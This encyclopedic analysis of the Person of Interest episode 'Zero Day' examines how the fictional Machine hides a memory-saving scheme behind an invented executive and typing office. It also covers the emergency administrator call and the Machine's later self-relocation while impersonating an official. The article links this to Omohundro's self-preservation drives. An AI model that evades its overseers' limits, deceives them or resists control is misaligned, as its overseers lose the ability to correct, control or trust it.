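# "Zero Day" (Person of Interest, 2013): the Machine's nightly memory wipe and its administrator

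## The series, the Machine and the events of the episode

"Zero Day" is the 21st and next-to-last episode of the second season of *Person of Interest*, an American crime drama with a science-fiction premise. Jonathan Nolan created the series, which ran on CBS for 103 episodes from September 2011 to June 2016. CBS first broadcast "Zero Day" on May 2, 2013. In it, viewers learn that the builder of the Machine, the surveillance AI at the centre of the story, made it erase its own memory every midnight. They also learn that after a catastrophic crash, the Machine will put itself under the command of whoever answers one particular telephone.

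### The Machine and its numbers

Harold Finch, a programmer, built the Machine for the US government after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Machine uses electronic communications and surveillance camera feeds to predict who is about to commit violence and against whom. In the narration that opens the first-season episodes, reproduced on IMDb, Finch says he designed it to detect terrorism, "but it sees everything". It therefore also detects murders that ordinary people are planning.

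The Machine sorts the cases it finds into relevant and irrelevant. It sends relevant cases, which are threats to national security, to a secret government programme whose agents hunt down the plotters and often kill them. Irrelevant cases are ordinary violent crimes, which the government does not want information about. The Machine deletes its list of these every night at midnight.

The Machine gives Finch only the Social Security number of someone who will be involved in a violent crime. He doesn't learn who the enemy is, where or when the violence will happen, or whether the person is the victim or the perpetrator. Mystery File (2020) attributes this to secrecy, since Finch uses the irrelevant list without the government's knowledge and such a small piece of data is hard to detect. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the government's own agents also get their cases as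 numbers. Someone has to investigate each number, and may guess wrong. In the first episode, the number belongs to a successful prosecutor who seems to be in danger but is one of the plotters.

Nathan Ingram, Finch's business partner, cared about the irrelevant cases before Finch did. In MetaFilter's recap of the first-season episode "No Good Deed", *Person of Interest* (2024), Ingram objects that everyone is relevant to someone, the day before the Machine is handed over to the government. Sources disagree about who then acted on this objection by creating the back door, a hidden way into the Machine through which the irrelevant numbers are sent out before deletion. Mystery File credits Finch. A plot summary on IMDb credits Ingram, and the flashbacks in "Zero Day" support that account.

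### Who wants what from it

Finch, a reclusive billionaire who lives under aliases taken mostly from birds, sold the Machine to the government for one dollar. He wants it to keep finding people in danger without becoming a person or falling into the wrong hands. John Reese, a former Green Beret and CIA officer whom the authorities believe to be dead, does the fieldwork and usually wants nothing from the Machine except the next number. Root, a hacker whose real name is Samantha Groves, thinks the Machine is a perfect intelligence and wants to set it free. She has already kidnapped Finch once, and killed an official after forcing him to reveal where the Machine was.

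Sameen Shaw used to kill terrorists for the government, acting on relevant numbers that she believed came from a department called Research, until her superiors tried to kill her too. She is hunting Root, who once tied her to a chair and threatened her with a hot iron. She wants nothing from the Machine, which nobody properly explains to her until the following episode. Ingram, who died before the main story, was the project's public face and wanted the Machine to save the people the government ignored. John Greer, a former British intelligence officer, runs Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company, and wants command of the Machine.

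Nolan made a similar distinction between these characters when he discussed Root before the season began. He said that many people in the story want to manipulate the Machine, while Root wants to free it. He also thought that Finch could relate to her argument.

### What happens in "Zero Day"

The trouble began three months earlier, in the episode of January 31, when Kara Stanton planted a virus in the Department of Defense's computers. Stanton had been Reese's partner in the CIA and was by then working for Greer. In March the Machine went silent for three days. By late April its numbers were coming too late to save anyone, and a countdown was running on Greer's phone.

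Nolan's crew called the shots that present the world as the Machine sees it "Machine Point of View", according to MetaFilter's recap of the season finale, "God Mode", also headed *Person of Interest* (2024). In "Zero Day", the damage to the Machine is visible from the start. The familiar opening sequence malfunctions, and so do the transitions between scenes, which pleased the reviewer in Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2013). Finch and Reese have gone ten days without a number, according to The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* review.

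Then a number arrives that belongs to Ernest Thornhill, the chief executive of a data-entry company, who is also buying up payphone companies. Atlanta Black Star's *'Person of Interest' Season 2 Episode 21* (2013), published on the day of broadcast, and Apple TV's *Zero Day* (2013) listing carry the same synopsis, which calls him "a tech millionaire so elusive no one has ever seen him". Recaps differ on which telephones he is after. Person of Interest Wiki's *Ernest Thornhill*, a fan-written page, places the companies in upstate New York, while Mark Oshiro, in *‘Person of Interest’: S02E21*, writes that Thornhill is trying to buy every payphone in Manhattan. The Doux reviewer could not see why anyone would want them.

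Root has spent weeks under a false name as assistant to the Special Counsel, the official who oversees the government's dealings with the Machine. She quits, holding him at gunpoint, then binds and gags him. She goes to Finch and threatens to hurt Grace Hendricks unless he helps her reach the Machine before the virus takes full effect. Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* mistakenly calls Grace Finch's wife. She was his fiancée and has believed him dead since 2010.

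Finch goes with Root because the threat leaves him little choice, and because both need to reach the telephone before Decima does. He knows Reese would never let him face Root alone, so he has Reese arrested. Shaw breaks Reese out of custody, and they go after Finch. Reese has planted a tracking device on Finch, which he tells Shaw he does to people he cares about. The Doux reviewer enjoyed the escape but thought it pointless, because Shaw was only solving a problem that Finch had created.

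At Thornhill's office, Finch and Root find rows of employees typing strings of characters into computers. According to Gizmodo's recap, the company recruited them online, and none of them knows what the work is for. The Machine invented Thornhill and uses his company to get around the memory wipe, which every midnight deletes what the Machine has learned and become. Root had not known about the wipe, and she is appalled.

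Reese and Shaw follow the trail and run into Greer and his gunmen. Greer tells Reese that the laptop the CIA once sent him and Stanton to China to recover had come from Finch. He also explains that Decima is waiting for the countdown to end, when the virus will force the Machine into a full restart. The Machine will then make a phone call and give whoever answers unrestricted command of it, as administrator, for a day. Reese and Shaw shoot their way out. The A.V. Club's reviewer could not understand why Reese left without killing Greer, and hoped that the writers were saving him for something grander.

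They all converge on the main branch of the New York Public Library, where a payphone will ring. Only Finch knows which one. He leads Root to it while Reese and Shaw encounter Decima's men elsewhere in the building. Root answers when the phone rings, but Finch has spliced the line so that the call also reaches a second payphone on the main floor. Reese, who is next to it, picks up and hears the Machine speak to him.

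The last scene left it unclear what Root had heard, and Oshiro wondered whether she was only pretending to talk to someone. "God Mode", a week later, showed that the Machine was speaking to Root and Reese separately. According to MetaFilter's recap, the Machine says "3 o'clock" to Root, who understands at once and leaves with Finch, and "4 o'clock" to Reese, who after a few seconds turns and shoots a Decima gunman in that direction, to his own surprise.

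Two sets of flashbacks take place shortly before Ingram's death. In one, Finch discovers that Ingram has been using the back door to rescue people alone. Ingram works from an abandoned library, one of fifteen that Finch bought after the 2008 crash, and the same building that Finch and Reese use in the present. He has saved five people and failed to save seven. Finch is unmoved. "People die," he tells Ingram. "They've been doing it for a long time." He shuts the back door, and immediately afterwards Ingram's own number comes up, but nobody is there to see it. Ingram dies in a bombing that the government arranges to stop him talking to a reporter. Finch learns only then that the Machine had listed him, and later continues Ingram's work with Reese.

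In the other set, Finch proposes to Grace in Washington Square Park, with a ring hidden in a copy of *Sense and Sensibility*. The scene is shot as if by a security camera, which the A.V. Club's reviewer found "faintly obscene". According to Doux Reviews, Finch guards against being watched by locking both their phones away and moving Grace farther from a camera before he asks. He has reason to be wary, because the Machine had picked Grace as a match for him during its testing phase and encouraged him to talk to her.

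In a subplot, a network of corrupt police officers called HR removes a dead man's gun from the scene of a shooting to make it look as if Detective Joss Carter, an ally of Finch and Reese, killed an unarmed man.

### The title and the broadcast

In computer security, a zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can exploit when its maker has had zero days to fix it. The term describes Decima's attack only loosely, because the virus grew out of code that Finch had written, but it fits Finch's position well enough. When the episode begins, he has no fix and the countdown is about to reach zero.

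The phrase also appears, reversed, in a conversation between Finch and Ingram about Grace, whom Finch means to marry under his own name after years of using aliases. According to Person of Interest Wiki, Ingram remarks that with Harold becoming himself again, this must be day one, and Finch replies that he has not asked her yet, so "technically, it would still be day zero". Finch still has not told Grace his real name by the time of the bombing. He then lets her believe that he died in it, because government agents are standing near her and coming forward would put her in danger.

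Amanda Segel and David Slack wrote the episode, and Jeffrey Hunt directed it. Segel and Nolan had earlier written "Relevance", the episode that introduced Shaw. Carrie Preston, who plays Grace, filmed her scenes for "Zero Day" and "God Mode" several months ahead, before leaving to work on another series. In the United States, 12.96 million people watched the episode on the night it aired, and recordings brought the total to 16.32 million. Both figures were the lowest of the season, though *Person of Interest* was still the fifth most-watched series on American network television that year. Reviewers liked the episode. The A.V. Club gave it an A-minus, and Doux Reviews gave it four pay phones out of four.

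When the episode aired, most viewers still thought of a government computer that read everyone's communications as fiction. About a month later, in early June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents copied by Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, which showed how much telephone and internet data the agency was collecting. In October, the Paley Center presented Nolan and his cast at its *Person of Interest* (2013) event in New York, with a note that the revelations had given the series "even greater relevance".

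## The nightly memory wipe and how the Machine got round it

### What the wipe deletes and what it leaves

The wipe deletes everything the Machine has learned, leaving only its core code and the relevant numbers. Keeping those numbers presumably lets it keep tracking terrorist plots that last longer than a day. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, the Machine rebuilds itself after the wipe in 1.618 seconds. That is the golden ratio to three decimal places, so it's probably a writers' joke.

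In a flashback in "B.S.O.D.", the first episode of the fifth season, the Machine asks Finch before the first wipe how it will learn from its mistakes or remember him. The line made sunbunny tear up (*Person of Interest BSOD*, 2016).

Something else must also survive the wipe, because the Machine remembers who works for it. According to the dates on Person of Interest Wiki, it recognised Reese as an asset in January 2012 and rang him on a payphone when Root kidnapped Finch that May. Its memory was wiped every night during the roughly four months in between, and it had not yet found a way round this. Either the core code includes a list of trusted people, or the Machine works out again each day, from records and camera footage, who Reese is and what he does.

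The nightly wipe erases the Machine's own memory but not the outside archives it reads, such as the National Security Agency's databases. A newly wiped Machine could read those archives again, though it would lose the conclusions it had drawn from them and any memory of having drawn them. The wipe therefore doesn't have to limit the Machine to one day's data. A commenter at Doux Reviews assumed it would, and thought the idea mad because nobody could tell a terrorist plot from an ordinary murder plot with so little data.

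Recaps often confuse the memory wipe with the Machine's deletion of the irrelevant list, which also happens at midnight. Person of Interest Wiki's page on Thornhill mentions both in a single sentence. Mark Oshiro describes the numbers sent to the administrator as the one exception to the memory wipe, but this confuses the irrelevant numbers that Finch receives with the relevant numbers that the Machine keeps. Deleting the irrelevant list erases the identities of people whom the government has chosen not to help, while the memory wipe erases the experience of the system that identified them. Finch could have switched off either one and kept the other. Ingram's back door got round the deletion of the list but did not preserve the Machine's memory.

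### Finch's reason

In "Zero Day", Finch explains that the Machine had "imprinted" on him as a child does on a parent. He thought the world needed a machine to protect it, not a person, and the Machine was starting to act like a person.

Viewers had already seen signs of this. In a flashback in "The Contingency", the first episode of the second season, Finch tests the Machine by playing blackjack in an Atlantic City casino. As he leaves early the next morning, the Machine saves him from a hit-and-run. Person of Interest Wiki's timeline dates the incident to the 614th day of the Machine's operation, in September 2003. In "The High Road", the Machine steers him towards Grace. Both acts were harmless and gave Finch reason to be grateful, but he hadn't asked for either. He had built the Machine to watch over everyone, and it was giving him special attention.

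According to the wiki's page on Thornhill, the Machine had altered its own code to look out for Finch. A nightly deletion would remove the attachment if it existed only in the Machine's memories, but if the Machine had written it into its core code, it would survive the rebuild unless Finch also restored a clean copy of the code. One Doux Reviews commenter wondered whether the imprinting could be removed at all.

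### Thornhill's typing office

The Machine's way round the wipe began in November 2012, when it opened a bank account with a balance of one penny for Ernest Thornhill, a man who doesn't exist. According to the wiki, the account held $20 million within 24 hours, which means the money doubled about every 47 minutes. The wiki doesn't explain how the Machine did this. The money paid for the data-entry company and the payphone companies.

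Each day before midnight, the Machine prints out its memories in encrypted form. The wipe then erases them at midnight. The next day, typists copy the printout into their computers, character by character, and the Machine gets its memories back. In Gizmodo's recap, Root calls the company "an external hard drive".

If the typists keep office hours, the Machine has no memories of its past during the night and early morning, recovers them gradually through the working day and has them all only in the evening. The typists can learn nothing from what they copy. The wiki identifies the text as Base64, a standard way of writing computer data with 64 ordinary characters. Anyone can decode Base64, so the Machine must have encrypted the data first. To read the text the next day, it needs a key stored somewhere the wipe doesn't reach, most likely in the core code.

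Several of the Doux commenters asked why the Machine used paper when it could copy its memories to a data centre or rent cloud storage. Finch's program may also delete anything the Machine has stored electronically, but be unable to erase paper records handled by people. Another commenter suspected that the paper was a plot device to show how desperate and primitive the Machine's measures had become, which seems just as likely.

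### Did the virus cause it?

Recaps differ on what prompted the scheme. In Gizmodo's recap, the Machine was holding on to its sense of self against a creator who wanted it dead, but it also used the company as it "got glitchier". Oshiro writes that the Machine acted to protect itself after Stanton released the virus.

The dates support Oshiro. CBS showed the episode with the virus in January 2013, but it is set earlier, and Person of Interest Wiki's timeline has Stanton uploading the virus on November 17, 2012. The Machine created Thornhill on November 19, and by then it had a bank account. The same timeline puts the first memory wipe in August 2006, so the Machine had gone through roughly 2,290 wipes before the attack without, as far as anyone knows, doing anything about them.

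The two-day gap suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. The virus gradually caused glitches and late numbers before the shutdown in April, so the Machine may not have noticed it within two days. It may instead have needed all those years to notice that it was older than a day. But the virus gives the Machine a motive that the wipe alone does not. As one Doux commenter put it, the Machine was trying to form a plan to save itself, and it couldn't do that while forgetting everything every day. On this reading, the Machine used the typing office to get round Finch's wipe so that it could defend itself against Decima.

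Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, published an argument in 2008 that fits this reading well. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he asked what a system with almost any goal would do if it always chose the action it expected to advance that goal most. His best-known example is a chess-playing robot, which will resist being unplugged even though nobody programmed it to protect itself, because it can't win games while switched off. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, and expected them to appear unless designers took explicit steps to counteract them. Another drive is gathering resources, since money and equipment help with most goals.

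The Machine's goal is to prevent violence, which gives it a reason to want $20 million. It also has a reason to keep its memories if they improve its chance of preventing the next attack, whether or not it feels anything about losing them.

Omohundro's argument doesn't fit the Machine perfectly, because the wipe doesn't switch it off for good and leaves its core code alone, so tomorrow's Machine will presumably pursue the same goal as today's. The argument therefore gives the Machine a reason to keep whatever is useful for its work, such as notes on the virus, and much less reason to keep its identity for its own sake. The printouts would settle the matter if anyone could read them, since pages about Decima would support Omohundro's explanation and pages about Finch would support Gizmodo's. The argument also requires a system that takes account of what happens after midnight, because one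 whose goal covered only today's numbers would have no reason to leave notes for tomorrow.

Omohundro discussed AI with the showrunners for the third-season DVD. That season came after "Zero Day", so the conversation doesn't show that he influenced the episode.

### The Machine sends Finch the number

Finch discovered this because the Machine sent him Thornhill's number after ten days of silence, not because he had been checking up on it. The A.V. Club calls the false identity "a protective smokescreen", and it had deceived Finch as well as everybody else for five months.

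The number could be a call for help as easily as a confession, so it does not show that the Machine was open with Finch, its maker, or that it never meant to deceive him. The Machine communicates with Finch by sending Social Security numbers, and it had none of its own until it invented a man who did. By the time it used the number, the virus had corrupted nearly 87 per cent of its data and shut down its primary operations. The Machine had kept its secret while that was useful, and may have given it up only because it needed rescuing.

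Alternatively, the Machine may have reported Thornhill as it would anyone else, without deciding to tell Finch anything. It reports people who are about to be involved in violence, and Decima wanted to stop Thornhill from buying up telephones. If Decima's gunmen believed he existed, they were planning to attack a man with a Social Security number, and that may have been enough for the Machine to report him. Whichever explanation is right, Finch had no way of his own to find out that his restriction had stopped working.

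### How much could the typists save?

One of the Doux commenters found the typing office hard to believe after calculating how much work it would involve. A very good typist makes about 300 keystrokes a minute, or 432,000 in 24 hours without a break. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, and the commenter's own home computers and external drive held more than two terabytes. At one keystroke per byte, a single terabyte would fill over 200 million pages and require more than two million people typing for 24 hours.

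More typists would be needed in practice because people work shifts and Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes. Compression would reduce the number, and the commenter allowed for shrinking the data to a hundredth of its size. The wiki lists the size of the whole Machine as 1,313.4 terabytes, though the same line also gives an implausibly larger figure. The table shows how many typists each case would need.

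| What the typists re-enter each day | Typing round the clock | On eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte, one keystroke per byte | 2.3 million | 6.9 million |
| 1 terabyte, in Base64 | 3.1 million | 9.3 million |
| 1 terabyte, compressed to a hundredth, one keystroke per byte | 23,000 | 69,000 |
| 1,313.4 terabytes, one keystroke per byte | 3 billion | 9.1 billion |

Saving the entire Machine during office hours would take more people than there are on Earth. The company in the episode has rows of desks. If it employs 100 typists working eight hours each, they can enter 14.4 million characters a day, which in Base64 encodes a little under 11 megabytes of data. They would also have to type almost perfectly, because one wrong character can spoil a stretch of encrypted data, and a typist copying meaningless characters can't notice a mistake. Data-entry firms deal with this by having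 two people type the same page and comparing the results, which would halve the daily amount.

Eleven megabytes is too little to store useful camera footage, but it can hold nearly two million words of plain text, about three times the length of *War and Peace*. The Machine could therefore keep a long diary and nothing else. Other commenters reached the same conclusion by comparing the Machine to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes, tattoos and photographs to record only what he most needs to know. The Machine could likewise save its interpretation of events, which would take up much less space than recordings of them.

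One commenter asked whether the typists restore only the previous day or the whole past, which would require the company to keep growing. The typists must re-enter everything the Machine is to remember every day, because the wipe spares none of it. If the Machine added a fixed amount to the record each night and removed nothing, the work and the staff would grow in proportion to the number of days. By the end of April, 162 days after the Machine invented Thornhill, 100 typists could re-enter only about 67 kilobytes, or 11,000 words, for each past day. The Machine can keep the company the same size indefinitely by rewriting the diary every evening at the same length, shortening old entries to make room for new ones, but its record of its early days will then be a summary of earlier summaries, rewritten more than a hundred times.

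### How does it find its own notes?

Another commenter asked, "How did the machine know it had all this memories if it was erased?" and suggested that it would either reach the same conclusion every day and look in the same place, or leave notes in the world that it would recognise. Both answers are reasonable. The core code doesn't change overnight, so a Machine facing the same problem should tend to choose the same hiding place.

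The typing office makes this easier still, because the Machine doesn't have to look for the text. The typists come in and type because Thornhill pays them to, and the Machine already reads everyone's electronic communications. Text that a hundred people are entering into networked computers should therefore reach it through its ordinary surveillance, and it only has to recognise the text as its own.

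Getting started was harder. The Machine needed more than a day to recruit staff online and equip an office, so the plan had to survive several nightly wipes before there was anybody to type it back in. Its ordinary surveillance would have helped here too, since each morning it could have found Thornhill's bank account, his company's papers and his job advertisements, and worked out from them what it had been doing.

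Current language models begin each conversation much as the Machine began each day after its midnight wipe. Training fixes the numerical weights that hold a model's abilities, and conversations don't change them, so the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless software supplies it with stored notes. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for the memory tool of its Claude models describes one way to do this, in which the model writes files to a directory and reads them when it starts a new session. The tool's standard instructions include a warning that the model's working text may be reset at any moment, and that it will lose any progress it hasn't written down. The files serve a similar purpose to the work of Thornhill's typists. However, the developer using the model controls the storage and can inspect the files, whereas Finch didn't know that his Machine was keeping notes.

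### The wipe as a limit

The memory wipe limits the Machine's capabilities by restricting what it can retain. It doesn't affect who may give the Machine orders. While the wipe works, the Machine can't build on last week's lessons, develop a plan over months or grow more attached to somebody year by year. The wipe seems to have worked for six years.

The wipe does much less to limit what the Machine can do in a day. The Machine still has all the abilities in its core code each morning, and according to the wiki it can run thousands of detailed simulations in a fraction of a second. Thornhill's $20 million took no more than 24 hours. The wipe also leaves any aims in the core code intact, and the Machine resumes them 1.618 seconds after midnight. A dangerous aim there would be just as dangerous the next day, although the Machine would have less time to act on it.

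The wiki also describes the Machine as able to update, repair and patch itself. If its patches survive the wipe, it can store information in its own code, and could have left itself a message there without hiring anyone. If they don't survive, it has to repair the same faults every day. Finch would have had to choose between a Machine that maintains itself and one that reliably loses its memory, and no recap mentions him raising the problem.

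The limit also weakened the Machine's defenses. Decima prepared its attack over five months, and Finch had left the Machine to defend itself with only one day of memory. If the virus drove the Machine to hire typists, the restriction failed partly because it made the Machine too weak to deal with an enemy Finch hadn't planned for.

Finch limited what the Machine could store internally, but he didn't stop it from putting information out into the world and reading it back later. To do this, it needed only money, a printer and people willing to type. Finch could have cut off its access to the money and the printer, but stopping it from reading the information back would have been harder, because he had built it to read everything.

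## The administrator and the emergency telephone call

Finch had a separate arrangement for deciding who may command the Machine, and Decima's whole plan depends on a weakness in it.

### What "Admin" means

"Admin", short for administrator, is the Machine's label for the person whose commands it accepts. Shots from the Machine's point of view show such labels, along with a coloured box around each face. The colour doesn't indicate authority. In MetaFilter's recap of "No Good Deed", the box around Henry Peck, a government analyst, turns from white to yellow once Finch tells him that the Machine exists, but Peck still can't give it commands. Reese can do a little more because the Machine classes him as its "primary asset". He receives the numbers when Finch is missing and can talk to the Machine through a street camera.

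In the September 2010 flashback in "Zero Day", Finch uses his authority as administrator to remove Ingram's status as auxiliary administrator. These ranks already existed a year earlier. In the first-season episode "No Good Deed", Ingram restarts the Machine in 2009, and it recognises him before he adds a program of his own.

Changing the administrator doesn't change what the Machine can do. If Greer had replaced Finch, the Machine would have been just as good at finding people and would presumably still have lost its memory at midnight.

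### A closed system

Finch tried to keep commands from reaching the Machine at all. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, the plan for the 2009 handover was for a freight train to take the hardware to a secure location, where nobody would have access to the servers or the operating system. The Machine's programming could change only if someone reached the hardware in person or if the Machine was responding to a cyber-attack, according to Person of Interest Wiki. Finch refused to allow remote access because a hacker could use it to take control. He also said he didn't know where the Machine was, although in "God Mode" he is able to take Root to the site.

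The Machine also gives out very little information. For a relevant case, it inserts a Social Security number into an FBI or National Security Agency report without indicating its source. For an irrelevant one, it rings a payphone and gives Finch coded titles and authors of library books. He looks up the books' Dewey Decimal numbers and combines them to get the Social Security number.

Restricting the Machine's output to numbers limits what it can do and protects the public from its owners. A government that receives only a number can't use the Machine to read a rival's messages.

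The drawback is that nobody can repair the Machine remotely, so Finch could not log in and remove the virus when it struck. Doux Reviews quotes a character in "Zero Day" as saying, "If we knew where it was maybe we could just unplug it."

### Ingram's back door

Before the handover, Ingram asked Finch what they would do if the government misused the Machine. Finch said that they had to trust the Machine, and that a back door could compromise it. Ingram secretly built one anyway and called it Contingency.

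When Finch finds out in 2010, he argues that the greater good matters more than the people on the irrelevant list. Oshiro called this "the most horrific reasoning". Finch also insists that he and Ingram shouldn't play God, a strange objection given that he has already decided which murders to ignore. According to The A.V. Club, he adds that Ingram "drank away" whatever technical skill he once had.

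A better argument for closing the back door was the risk of exposure. The government was killing people who knew about the Machine, and every rescue made it more likely that someone would ask how Ingram had known the person was in danger. If the secret came out, the Machine might also stop preventing terrorist attacks. Finch gives Ingram part of this warning in "God Mode", after the engineers who installed the Machine have begun to disappear, though he later takes the same risk himself for years with Reese.

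Ingram's sharpest reply also comes in "God Mode", after he decides to talk to a reporter. He tells Finch that he has never trusted anyone, "Not me, not The Machine," and asks whether Finch has told his fiancée his real name. Finch had asked Ingram to trust the Machine, and then stopped it from telling Ingram whom to save.

Finch couldn't delete the Contingency program, so he suspended it and removed Ingram's access. He did this from the library in New York more than a year after the hardware had left the city, which should have been impossible in a system without remote access. The most likely explanation is that Ingram's back door could receive commands as well as send out numbers. If so, Finch had been right that building a back door was dangerous.

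Recaps differ on whether Ingram's number came up just before or just after Finch shut the program down. Gizmodo puts it after, while Doux Reviews and MetaFilter's recap of "God Mode" put it before. Either way, nobody saw it. Person of Interest Wiki dates the shutdown to September 13 and Ingram's death to September 26, so a warning might have given the two men almost two weeks to act. The Machine had correctly identified Ingram as being in danger, but Finch, its administrator, had turned off the warnings, and nobody else had the authority to turn them back on. Finch restored them on the night Ingram died and asked the Machine whether it had known.

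### The call to the library

Finch left one way into the closed system after a crash, the emergency call that Greer describes to Reese. Decima's virus triggers the call by flooding the Machine with false data until it can no longer operate. After the full restart, or hard reset, the Machine's display reads "SEEKING ADMIN...", as quoted on TV Tropes' *God Mode* page. The Machine then rings the library payphone, asks, "Can you hear me?" and gives whoever answers 24 hours of access.

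Root works out the purpose of the call. She says that a programmer like Finch would have made a catastrophic crash trigger "a remote debugging protocol", a way to find and fix faults from a distance. The call therefore provides, for one day, the remote access that Finch otherwise refused.

Decima causes the crash to get the call. A day in command would let Greer find almost anyone, and might let him keep control for longer. The Machine accepts changes to its programming when under attack, so the day after the virus takes effect would be a good time to make them. Decima knows that a payphone will ring but not which one, so it has people watching payphones all over Manhattan. The A.V. Club's reviewer called the idea of needing a small army to cover the few payphones that still work "a punch line waiting to happen".

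This may also be why Thornhill was buying payphone companies, which the episode never properly explains. Some of the Doux commenters thought the Machine was saving the telephones from removal because it needed them to send Finch his numbers. Another suggested that it was buying the companies to disable the telephones, which its programming didn't let it do directly. The reviewer wondered whether it was trying to hide which telephone would ring. Oshiro connects the purchases with the emergency call because Decima was trying to stop the purchases and wanted to answer the call.

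The connection with the call seems the most convincing because the Machine invented Thornhill two days after Stanton uploaded the virus. Phone companies had been removing payphones for years without provoking such a response. The owner of a line can also disconnect it or redirect its calls, so the Machine could have kept the call away from Decima while still ringing the number Finch had programmed.

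Finch eventually reroutes the call by hand. Root has threatened Grace, so he can't safely keep Root from the telephone, but he splices the line so that she isn't the only administrator. After "God Mode", the reviewer at Doux Reviews was still puzzled about how and why two people had got access. Finch's procedure seems to have had no rule for two administrators, and the Machine talks to both.

### What an administrator can do in a day

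For 24 hours, the Machine gives Root and Reese more than numbers, including where gunmen are standing. Root has it switch from spoken directions to tones, which she follows to shoot two men through a door. When Finch loses his glasses, it directs her to a stranger in a park with the same prescription. Reese asks for a car and gets a yellow Ferrari. On the way, he and Shaw save a man from gangsters and shoot a jilted man in the knee outside a church before he can kill the bride and groom. TV Tropes points out that they can skip the investigation and go straight to the person about to attack. The limit on the Machine's output had kept Finch and Reese from doing this for two seasons.

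This access has limits. Reese asks a camera where Finch is and gets no answer. Gizmodo's *The best hour of science fiction television I've watched in forever* (2013) explains that Finch programmed the Machine not to state its own location. The Machine instead sends Reese to Arthur Koestler's *The Ghost in the Machine* in the library, and behind the shelf he finds a safe with a map of three possible sites. It also interrupts his search for Finch with the numbers of strangers who need help. Some of Finch's rules evidently override the administrator's wishes, but none prevents the administrator from using the Machine to kill people.

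### Would the procedure have protected the Machine?

The Doux reviewer described the emergency call as "a stupid plan", and most of her objections are sound. The Machine can recognise faces and voices, but after a hard reset it accepts anyone who picks up the right telephone, without checking who they are.

This leaves secrecy as the main protection, but by the time of "Zero Day" both Greer and Root know about the call. Root could infer much of the design because she thinks like Finch. Cryptographers have warned since the 1880s against systems that are safe only while their design stays secret, because a leaked design is harder to change than a leaked password.

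Finch also has to be alive and near the library. Earlier in the season, he planned for Reese to carry on after his death, but he never told Reese about the telephone. If Finch had died, a stranger might have answered. One Doux commenter bet that Finch would have arranged for Reese to get the call, but that seems to give Finch too much credit, since Reese has to learn about it from Greer. The call in "Zero Day" comes at midnight, when the library should have few visitors, but a crash at another time might have made the telephone ring in the middle of the afternoon.

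In Finch's defence, a closed system needs some way to recover. Without one, a serious fault could stop the Machine or leave it running with nobody able to correct it. A strict identity check might also fail just when he needed it, because a crash can damage the records it relies on. A telephone number stored in the core code is much more likely to survive. The series shows this kind of failure in the fifth season. When Finch rebuilds the Machine, it can't recognise faces properly and mistakes its friends for enemies.

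A password could also have been stored there, though, and would have kept out Decima's gunmen unless they had forced Finch to reveal it. The time limit is a better precaution because an intruder loses control after a day without anyone having to intervene. Root, for example, loses her access while she is standing at the door of the Machine's vault, asking for the entry code.

The worst flaw is that an attacker can start the procedure. Finch designed it to deal with a crash, and Decima can cause a crash whenever it likes. Similarly, real attackers exploit "forgotten password" services because getting a new password can be easier than discovering the old one.

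At the end of the reboot, the Machine displays binary code that translates as "Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?" This line from the Roman poet Juvenal means "Who will guard the guards themselves?" and is better known as "Who watches the watchmen?" Juvenal was writing about husbands who hire guards to keep their wives faithful, and wives who start by seducing the guards. People now quote the line about police, spies and governments. The Machine watches everyone and the administrator commands the Machine, but the emergency procedure doesn't provide for anyone to supervise the administrator.

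### The virus within the virus

"God Mode" reveals that Finch had prepared for an attack on the Machine. He had decided that he had given it to the wrong people and wanted to free it, but he had designed it to accept changes only when attacked. He expected that someone would eventually try to seize it, so he arranged for the attackers to build their weapon from his code. In the code on the laptop that reached Decima, he had hidden a virus that would teach the Machine to protect itself.

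Recaps differ on how the laptop got to China. According to TV Tropes, Finch admits that he sold it to the Chinese. The Doux reviewer was certain a week before "God Mode" that Finch would never do that, and after the episode had the impression that even Finch didn't know how it got there.

When Root and Finch reach the vault at Hanford, a nuclear site in Washington state, they find a caretaker and some leftover wiring, but the Machine is gone. It had ordered its own removal, one server at a time, so that it never had to shut down. The caretaker had telephoned Special Counsel to confirm the order, and the Machine had evidently answered in Special Counsel's voice. Finch tells Root that he has already set the Machine free, but admits to Reese that he had only hoped the vault would be empty.

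According to Person of Interest Wiki, the move took five weeks. Root arrives about a day after answering the telephone, so the Machine must have begun moving about a month before the call, while Decima's countdown was still running. It made the call anyway and helped both administrators for a day. Finch's hidden virus would have stopped Greer from keeping the Machine, but perhaps not from using it for 24 hours. Nobody finds out whether the Machine would have obeyed Greer, but Finch's rush to the library suggests he thought it might.

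His plan also required an attack to succeed, which harmed other people. The wiki lists four who died because the virus delayed their numbers. Reese was in China recovering the laptop when he might have been saving Jessica, a woman he had loved, from the man who killed her. Finch apologises for this, but Reese doesn't blame him and says his life changed years earlier, when he failed to speak up in an airport.

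### Who commands the Machine afterwards

Finch tells Special Counsel that the Machine now controls itself and will keep sending numbers if it wants to. Within days, it resumes sending them to both Finch and the government. It also telephones Root in a psychiatric hospital and asks, "Can you hear me?" This time the Machine has chosen her without her looking for the telephone. In Gizmodo's *Person of Interest‘s Nolan* interview, published the day "God Mode" aired, Nolan had said that a newly sentient Machine might have mixed emotions about Finch, its "creator and captor".

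In "Aletheia", a third-season episode, Control, the head of the government programme, tortures Root to get administrative access so that she can give the Machine orders. The Machine answers through Root: "I don't belong to anyone anymore." According to TV Tropes' *Recap*, it goes on to tell Control that she belongs to it, that it protects her, and that she mustn't question its judgment.

Finch becomes Admin again in "SNAFU", the second episode of the fifth season. The rebuilt Machine has lost its sense of time, so everything it has recorded seems to be happening today, including Finch's 42 attempts to kill earlier versions of it. It treats Finch and Root as threats and hires an assassin to kill Reese. Finch shows it pictures of the people they have saved and explains what they did to help. Once the Machine can put events in order, it labels him Admin. He has to persuade the Machine that he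 deserves this authority, which he could have had in "Zero Day" by picking up a telephone.

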